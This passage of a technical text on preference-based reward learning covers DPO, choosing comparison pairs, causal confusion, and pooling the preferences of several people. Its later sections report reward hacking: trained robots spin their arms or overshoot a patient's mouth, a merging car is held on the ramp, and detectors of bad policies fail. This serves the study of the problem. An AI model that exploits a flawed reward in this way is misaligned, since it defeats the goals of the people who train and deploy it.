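Some methods use preferences to improve behaviour directly. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, start from a partial order on trajectories, in which some pairs may be incomparable. For each trajectory, they compare the probabilities that two policies produce it or one at least as good. One policy is better if its probability is never lower than the other's and is higher for at least one trajectory.

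In the earlier example, one policy produces run A 90 per cent of the time and D otherwise, while the other always produces B. The first is more likely to produce A (probability 0.9 against 0) but less likely to produce B or better (0.9 against 1). Neither policy is better by this rule, so the order on policies is also partial. The max-margin weights, however, would favour the first policy.

The algorithm, preference-based policy iteration, learns which actions are better in which states. It takes a sample of states and tries pairs of actions in each. After each action, a simulator follows the current policy to the end of the run. If the runs that begin with one action are significantly better, the algorithm records a preference for that action. It then trains a model to rank the actions in any state, adopts a new policy of taking the top-ranked action, and repeats the process.

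An older method learned from a state only if one action beat all the others. The preference-based method needed only one clear difference between any two actions, so it could use more of the sampled states. With nine actions available, it could use 78 per cent of them in a pole-balancing task, compared with 27 per cent for the older method. In the mountain car task, it could use 54 per cent, compared with 15 per cent. As the number of actions grew, the preference-based method produced successful policies significantly more often than the older one.

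Fürnkranz and colleagues also applied it to a simulation of cancer treatment. An earlier study had assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death, a number they call rather arbitrary. They needed no such number because they ranked any treatment the patient survived above one the patient did not. If the patient survived both treatments, one ranked above the other only if it was at least as good on both tumour size and toxicity. By contrast, the program that supplied APRIL's preferences added the two measures.

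On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy had a significantly lower death rate than four fixed doses and a random one. But it needed 60 comparisons for every sampled state in every round, far too many for a person to make. The method therefore suits problems where someone can write down a rule for comparing outcomes but can't quantify the trade-offs between them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, keeps the Bradley–Terry model but does without a separate reward model. Developers commonly want a language model to earn more reward while staying close to a reference version of itself. The best policy for that aim multiplies the reference probability of each response y by e^(r(y)/β), where β now sets how closely it must stay to the reference, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

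r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

Here π is the new policy and π_ref the reference. The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other, the loss becomes

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ is the logistic curve, as before

Suppose β = 1 and training raises the probability of the preferred response from 20 to 30 per cent while lowering the other from 30 to 20. The difference in reward is then log 1.5 − log(2/3) = 0.81, so the implied probability that a person would choose the preferred response is 0.69. The procedure is ordinary training on a fixed set of pairs. As with the logistic fit, the loss on consistent answers keeps falling as the difference in reward grows, so something else has to stop the training.

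A language model can compute the probability of its entire response, but the outcome of a robot's run also depends on pedestrians and traffic. And a method that produces only a policy gives the owner no reward weights to inspect or reuse on a different robot.

### When comparisons help, and which pairs to collect

If people can give scores, we can fit the scores directly or fit the differences between them. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results about which is better. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains the conflict with a theory in which rewards include an unknown amount that depends on the situation but not on the action taken.

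Suppose the robot's owner values a parcel at 2 and a near-collision at −3. On Monday the owner scores A at 4 and C at 2. On Tuesday, in a better mood, the owner adds 2 points to every score, giving B 5 and D −1. Fitting w·μ to the four scores by least squares gives weights of (2.28, −2.53), which put the penalty for a near-collision at 1.11 parcels instead of 1.5. Fitting the two same-day differences gives exactly (2, −3), because Tuesday's extra points cancel.

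However, the four scores here provide only two same-day differences, and each difference contains the random error of two scores. Lee and colleagues prove upper bounds on the error of both methods and show that with linear rewards neither is always better. Differences avoid the bias from situation-specific amounts, but they can be less precise, especially when actions that differ in the important respect seldom occur in the same situation. In a simulation without this bias, direct scores gave better decisions as long as those actions sometimes occurred in the same situation. As the bias grew, differences began to give better decisions.

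Lee and colleagues also fitted linear rewards to a language model's internal representation of its responses, using 800 training prompts. With 64 or more scored responses per prompt, differences worked better for all three sources of scores. With 512 responses, using differences reduced the reward lost through picking the wrong response by 10, 13 and 24 per cent. Their theory covers squared errors on numerical scores, and they leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley–Terry model.

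Pukdee and colleagues study a common way to make comparisons for language models. The model writes N responses, someone picks the best, and the comparison pairs it with either the worst or a random one of the others. A larger N makes the winners clearer, but the comparisons cover fewer kinds of pair.

In the robot example, the learned weights depend heavily on which runs we compare. If we always compare the best of the four runs with the worst, we only ever get A ≻ D, and the max-margin weights are (−0.1, −0.3), which penalise deliveries. If we compare the best with a random other run, we eventually get A ≻ B, A ≻ C and A ≻ D, and the weights are (1, −2).

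Pukdee and colleagues also derive the exact reward that a Bradley–Terry fit approaches with unlimited data, for a version in which the rejected response is an independent draw. The reward is the logarithm of a response's frequency as the best of N divided by its frequency in ordinary sampling. It preserves the true order, but the gaps depend on N. If the robot's four runs are equally common, A leads B by 0.34 when N is 2 and by 2.24 when N is 8. The owner's opinion of the runs is the same in both cases, so the gap doesn't measure how strongly the owner prefers A.

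In the synthetic test, a large N worked best with few comparisons and a small N with many. With 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On real prompts, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 matched the accuracy of 8,192 with N = 2. Small values of N eventually matched the accuracy of larger ones there but did not exceed it.

They therefore recommend a large N when human judgements are scarce. But a large N saves effort only if people can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as they might with images. If people instead compare responses in pairs in a knockout tournament, finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons. At that rate, 2,048 winners would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with N = 2. The paper allows only about log₂ N comparisons per tournament, or 4 for 16 responses, but that is the number of rounds.

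### Choosing a method

The max-margin and logistic fits are both quick and easy to interpret for the delivery robot, which has two features and a few answers. A Bayesian fit is worth the extra computation before the owner relies on a close decision. The other methods become more useful when the features are unknown, the feedback is mixed, or the policy is a language model.

| Method | Data needed | Assumption about errors | Output | Uncertainty | Cost | Suitable use |
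|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin with slack | Comparisons, known features | No probabilities; shortfalls add up | One weight vector | None, but a range if answers are consistent | One convex problem | Few features, mostly reliable answers |
| Linear Bradley–Terry | The same, ideally with repeated questions | Mistakes are likelier when scores are close | One weight vector | Probability of each answer only | One convex problem | Noisy answers |
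| Bayesian weights | Comparisons and a prior | Usually Bradley–Terry | Distribution over weights | Full distribution | Repeated sampling | Choosing questions, cautious decisions |
| LEOPARD | Comparisons, demonstrations, partial rankings | Mistakes are likelier when scores are close | Neural reward and policy | None | Repeated reward and agent training | Mixed feedback |
| T-REX and D-REX | Ranked demonstrations, or unranked ones plus a simulator | Bradley–Terry; for D-REX, noise makes behaviour worse | Neural reward | None | Network training, then one agent | Images and other raw observations |
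| Preference-based policy iteration | A simulator and a rule for comparing runs | Repeated trials average out chance | Policy | None | Very many simulated runs | Goals with no agreed exchange rate |
| DPO | Pairs of responses, a reference model | Bradley–Terry | Language model | None | One round of training | Language models |

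## When can weights that fit the ranking still be wrong?

A learned reward can agree with almost every comparison, including held-out ones, and still train an agent to do the wrong thing. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fitted neural reward models to 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. A program labelled the comparisons using a known true reward. They then trained some agents on the learned reward and others on the true one.

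| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse agents higher scores than the better ones, so the fault was in the reward, and training the agents for longer would not have fixed it. The reward models were neural networks, but weights on a short list of features can fail for similar reasons, which are easier to trace in the delivery-robot example.

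### Features that never vary, or always vary together

A feature that never differs between the compared behaviours gets a weight of zero, so the agent ignores it. In the earlier battery example, the robot would drain its battery to deliver one extra parcel.

Features that always change together are harder to notice, because their weights are not zero. Suppose we also record distance, and each of the four runs covered one kilometre per parcel. The entries for parcels and kilometres are then equal in every difference vector, so the comparisons restrict only the sum of the two weights. The max-margin weights on parcels, near-collisions and kilometres are (1, −3, 1). All four runs score the same as before, but half the weight on parcels has moved to kilometres. (The equal split depends on the units we use for distance.) A robot that drives 10 kilometres around an empty car park and delivers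 nothing now scores 10, while run A scores 4.

Something similar happened in the reaching task, where a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. The reward model's input included each joint's speed, which plays no part in the true reward. Speed was slightly higher in the better training examples, so the model learned to reward it a little. The trained arm folded up and spun very fast, which earned a higher learned reward than reaching the target. Tien and colleagues found that performance improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features they removed from the input.

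We should remove a feature only if we know it is irrelevant. If we don't, we can compare behaviours in which the linked features do not change together. Suppose the owner sees two runs, each with two parcels and no near-collisions, and prefers the one that covers 2 kilometres to the one that covers 3. Adding this comparison changes the weights to (3, −3, −1), so the robot now loses a point for each kilometre it drives. Such pairs are easy to produce with imagined trajectories, because we can choose each feature's total separately.

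We can check for this problem before fitting by writing the difference vectors as the rows of a matrix and computing its rank. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. If it is less than the number of features, we can change the weights in some way without affecting any of the recorded comparisons. In the first version of the distance example, we can do this by adding 1 to the parcel weight and subtracting 1 from the kilometre weight.

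### Missing features

If nobody measured something the owner cares about, the fit can compensate by changing the other features' weights. Suppose runs B and D each crossed a flower bed, and the owner's true values are 2 for a parcel, −1 for a near-collision and −2 for crossing a flower bed. The four runs are then worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, which gives the usual ranking. But the robot records only parcels and near-collisions, so the max-margin weights are (2, −3), and a near-collision counts three times as much as it should. The robot would cross a flower bed to avoid one near-collision, which leaves the owner worse off.

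No comparison needs slack here, so checking for large slack would not reveal the problem. If we also record flower beds, the weights become (2, −1.5, −1.5). These are closer to the owner's values but not exact, because near-collisions and flower beds still vary together across runs A, B and C.

In a separate test on the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid some of the information that the true reward depends on. The success rate fell from 97 to 4 per cent. The robot still brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward, with the same information hidden, succeeded 99 per cent of the time. The hidden information was therefore necessary for learning the right reward but not for doing the task.

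One response is to learn an extra feature from the comparisons. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021, *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*) tried this on a simulated car that has to deal with another car changing lanes. They started with four hand-written features, for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions. They then added a fifth, computed by a small neural network, and trained the network together with the weights.

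Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions chosen for them and then 75 standard questions. The researchers used the first set to fit and select the models and the second to test them. The extra feature improved prediction accuracy by 2 to 21 per cent for every driver except the one whose answers the four original features already predicted best.

With the original features, the best trajectory was almost the same for every driver except one, who had often chosen trajectories that went backwards. With the extra feature, the best trajectories differed more between drivers, and all were safe except the one for the driver whose predictions had not improved. An added feature can therefore make a reward worse when the existing features already explain most of a driver's choices, so it is worth keeping only if it improves predictions on held-out comparisons.

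The network received the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car. The original features already used these measurements, so the improvement came from a better formula, not new information. A network that received the same inputs as the robot's two features could not discover the flower bed. Katz and colleagues ran into this limit when their network, which received only the distance to the other car, could not tell whether that car was in front or behind. When they added an input that helped show this, the feature learned for one driver distinguished the two cases, and that driver turned out to prefer being in front.

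### Scores far outside the data

The owner has ranked only runs with at most three parcels and three near-collisions. The weights (2, −3) give a run with 30 parcels and 10 near-collisions a score of 30, compared with 4 for run A. But the owner might well consider a robot that nearly hits ten people unacceptable, however many parcels it delivers.

A Bayesian fit would not reveal this problem, because every penalty consistent with the ranking, between one and two parcels, puts the new run far above A. All of these weight vectors assume that the tenth near-collision is no worse than the first, and that assumption may be wrong.

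Such errors matter more than their frequency suggests, because training searches for the behaviour with the highest fitted score, which favours overrated behaviours as well as good ones. Suppose ten behaviours are equally good, and their fitted scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. The behaviour with the highest score is then overrated by about 1.5 points on average. With 1,000 behaviours, the average is about 3.2 points. An agent that can find more kinds of behaviour is therefore more likely to find one that the reward badly overrates.

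This problem is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a high learned reward accompanies real quality early in training, until further optimisation favours worse outputs that score well.

In the feeding task, most training runs brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, so a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth nearly always meant a better run. The learned reward favoured lower signed distances instead of distances close to zero, and the trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the patient's head. Testing on held-out comparisons could not reveal this error because they came from the same kind of runs. In another test by Tien and colleagues, reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out data produced worse agents than models with 98.5 per cent.

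In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured how flawed rewards affect agents as they become more capable. They built nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a video game, then trained policy networks of different sizes on each. For five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned less true reward, and for four of those five the drop was sudden.

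One of the four sudden drops occurred in a task where cars merge onto a highway. The true aim included short journeys, but the flawed reward measured average speed instead. Small networks let the merging car join the traffic, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway did not have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never finished its journey.

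Four of the nine rewards had the right features with the wrong weights, and only one of these led to worse behaviour as the networks grew. The other five measured the wrong thing, left something out or covered too small an area, and four of these led to worse behaviour. Nine hand-built examples can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that finding the right features deserves at least as much attention as refining the weights. Wrong weights can still do harm, though. One such reward, in the video game, caused no trouble as the networks grew, but training on it for longer eventually lowered the true reward.

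The flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even on the trained agents' behaviour. A high Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on recorded runs therefore does not rule out reward hacking.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They report results for three detectors, each of which did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one of five tests. Tien and colleagues penalised agents for straying from the training data, but this made performance even worse.

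A more promising reply is to ask people about the trained agent's behaviour. Suppose we show the owner the run with 30 parcels and 10 near-collisions, and the owner prefers A. This requires a penalty above 2.8 parcels per near-collision, while B ≻ C requires one below 2, so no weights on the two features satisfy both. Adding a feature that counts near-collisions after the third allows weights of (2, −3, −3.86), which satisfy every comparison. This run then scores 3, just below A. An agent trained with the new weights may find another behaviour that scores too high, so the owner has to watch it, compare again and refit until the agent's behaviour is acceptable.

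### Judging decisions instead of results

A max-margin fit assumes that people prefer the behaviour with the higher total reward. They may instead be judging how good the decisions were, especially when they see only a short clip of a longer run.

Suppose the owner watches two clips that start at the same depot, from which the robot could still deliver four parcels. In the first clip, the robot delivers one parcel and then turns into a long dead end, which leaves time for only one more. In the second, it delivers nothing during the clip but heads straight for a building where it can deliver all four. The first clip contains more reward, but the owner may sensibly prefer the second. The difference vector is then (−1, 0), so the fit would give deliveries a negative weight.

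Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people prefer the clip with less regret. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V*(start) − (reward in the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the highest return that the robot can still earn from a state. With 2 points per parcel, V* is 8 at the depot. The first clip earns 2 and ends where 2 more are possible, so its regret is 8 − (2 + 2) = 4. The second earns nothing but keeps all 8 within reach, so its regret is 0. The probability of preferring one clip is a logistic function of the difference in regret, which gives the second clip 98 per cent. The Bradley–Terry model applied to the rewards inside the clips gives it only 12 per cent.

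When chance affects the outcome, regret measures how good each decision was on average, regardless of the actual result. Buying a losing lottery ticket has the same regret as buying a winning one, although the winning ticket brings far more reward.

Knox and colleagues prove that, given unlimited preferences based on regret covering every pair of clips of a certain length, any reward that fits them best has the same optimal policies as the true reward. This is not always true of preferences based on the sum of rewards. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble has an even chance of winning some points or losing 10. If people answer without error, they rank winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing, whether a win earns 9 points or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if a win earns more than 10.

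Weights that fit the ranking can also discourage the agent from finishing its task. If the clips have equal length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes every clip's total by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But adding 2 can turn a reward of −1 per step, which makes the agent hurry to its goal, into +1, which makes it avoid the goal for as long as possible.

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants the rules and rewards of a simulated delivery task, then asked them to compare short clips. After removing people who had not understood the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 participants. The average logistic loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for the sum of rewards and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model therefore gave the participants' actual answers a probability of about 57 per cent (as a geometric mean), and the sum-of-rewards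 model about 54 per cent. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. When they learned rewards from small sets of these answers, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often. With large sets, both models always did.

Regret is harder to use in a fit because V* depends on the weights we are trying to find. Knox and colleagues approximate it by computing the feature totals of several policies in advance and using whichever policies score best under the current weights. Using this approximation in a max-margin problem would make the constraints nonlinear, so the problem would no longer be a simple quadratic program.

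Comparing complete runs is often easier. The two models agree when both behaviours start in the same state, continue to the end of the task and involve no chance. The robot's owner could then judge either the decisions or the results without distorting the fitted weights.

Another option is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this on similar delivery tasks in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught ten participants to calculate the sum of rewards and ten to calculate regret, and gave ten others no such training. Both kinds of training moved people's answers significantly towards the intended model.

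Training people to use regret produced better learned rewards than no training, but training them to use the sum of rewards produced worse ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits on what sums of rewards can reveal. Training people to follow a model more closely does not help if their answers then lack information needed for the fit.

In practice, nobody knows the true reward of the task they want people to judge, so the training has to use a different task. When participants trained on the delivery task and then judged a new one, training in the sum of rewards still had a significant effect on their answers, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that people were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a new set of rules. Untrained people's answers were also fairly close to the regret model already, which left less room for improvement.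 Even so, both trained groups' answers produced better rewards on the new task than untrained people's answers did.

Changing the question is much easier. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but statistically significant shift in answers towards the sum of rewards. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not produce a statistically significant shift towards regret. Someone who has to use short clips with a max-margin fit could therefore ask about immediate outcomes, but complete runs are safer because the effect is small.

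### Pooling several people's comparisons

The fit also treats all comparisons as if they came from one person with one set of values. When they come from several people who want different things, combining them is a kind of vote, and the soft-margin problem can produce weights that most voters reject.

Suppose two people rank the robot's runs A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D and a third ranks them in reverse. We fit all six pairs from each person. For any K of 3 or more, the weights are (0.8, −0.6), and A, B, C and D score 1.6, 1.8, 0.8 and 0.6. B scores highest, although two of the three people rank A first.

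This happens because the hinge loss depends on the size of each lead. Run D has far more near-collisions than the others, so a high penalty puts it a long way behind them. Given the third person's answers, those long leads add a lot to the loss, so the fit lowers the penalty to 0.75 parcels, which is too low to keep A ahead of B.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), study this problem using two requirements from voting theory:

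- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one behaviour to another, the result must rank it higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some weights produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the result must be that ranking.

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons can violate both, even if everyone supplies a complete ranking without mistakes. The proof covers a broad family of convex losses, which they say includes the hinge loss. In their counterexample, a majority and a minority rank most of the options in opposite orders, but everyone prefers one option to another that is nearly identical. The larger disagreements mainly determine the weights that minimise the total loss, and those weights rank the two nearly identical options in the wrong order.

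The theorem uses a loss without the term ½‖w‖², so it does not directly cover the soft-margin problem, but its conclusion still holds there. When K is large enough, the extra term has too little influence to correct the order in the counterexample. For a smaller K, recording the features in smaller units has the same effect as raising K, so a violation exists for every K.

One way to satisfy the majority requirement is to replace the individual answers with the majority's answer on each pair. In the example with three people, this leaves the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D with no conflicts, and the weights return to (2, −3). But Ge and colleagues prove that any method that uses only majority answers can violate Pareto optimality. The majority answers can form a ranking that no weights can reproduce, and they don't show which pairs were unanimous and must not be reversed.

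The proposed rule therefore also uses the unanimous preferences. It counts how many other behaviours each behaviour beats by a majority. It then considers only the behaviours that some weights can rank first without overturning a unanimous preference, and gives first place to the one with the highest count. It fills second place in the same way, and so on. The rule satisfies both requirements, and linear programs can compute it efficiently. There are always weights that reproduce the final ranking, so we can fit them with a hard margin.

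The rule requires the majority preference on every pair, which is hard to get if each person compares only a few. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the majorities from a sample, or fitting weights to each person's answers and using them to fill in the rest of that person's ranking. Their results are theoretical, and they did not test whether the rule leads to better-trained agents. The rule is meant for people whose values differ. If everyone wants the same thing but some people make mistakes, it is reasonable to pool the answers in a model of those mistakes.

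Even a fair vote produces one set of weights for everyone. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) instead divide people into groups and learn separate weights for each. They assume that people broadly agree on what each value means, such as what counts as safe driving, but disagree about how much it matters. Each person compares trajectories on every value separately and then overall. They use the comparisons on each value to train a reward for that value, shared by all groups, and the overall comparisons to determine the groups' weights.

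The method alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers and refitting the rewards and weights. Meanwhile, it trains a policy that can follow any group's weights and asks people to compare the policy's trajectories. These extra questions are meant to catch rewards that fit the original comparisons but lead to bad behaviour.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems. In the first, 15 firefighters had between them five ways of weighing professional conduct against saving lives by any means. The method found four or five groups, whose weights reproduced 97 per cent of the firefighters' overall preferences, compared with 92 per cent for an existing method. In the second, 28 car users had between them 14 ways of weighing arrival, safety and comfort. The method placed them in four to six groups and reproduced 91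 per cent of their preferences, compared with 89 per cent for the existing method.

The artificial users were well suited to the test because each one's preferences came from a weighted sum of shared rewards, as the method assumes. Real people may disagree about what "safe" means as well as how much it matters. They would also have to answer several questions about every pair. Some groups ended up with different weights but the same behaviour, so the number of groups can overstate how many policies people need.

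Separate weights are most useful when each group can have its own agent, or when one agent can switch between sets of weights. For example, a delivery company could use different weights in different neighbourhoods. But if customers who want more deliveries share a street with residents who want fewer near-collisions, the two groups still have to agree on one set of weights for the robot that serves that street.
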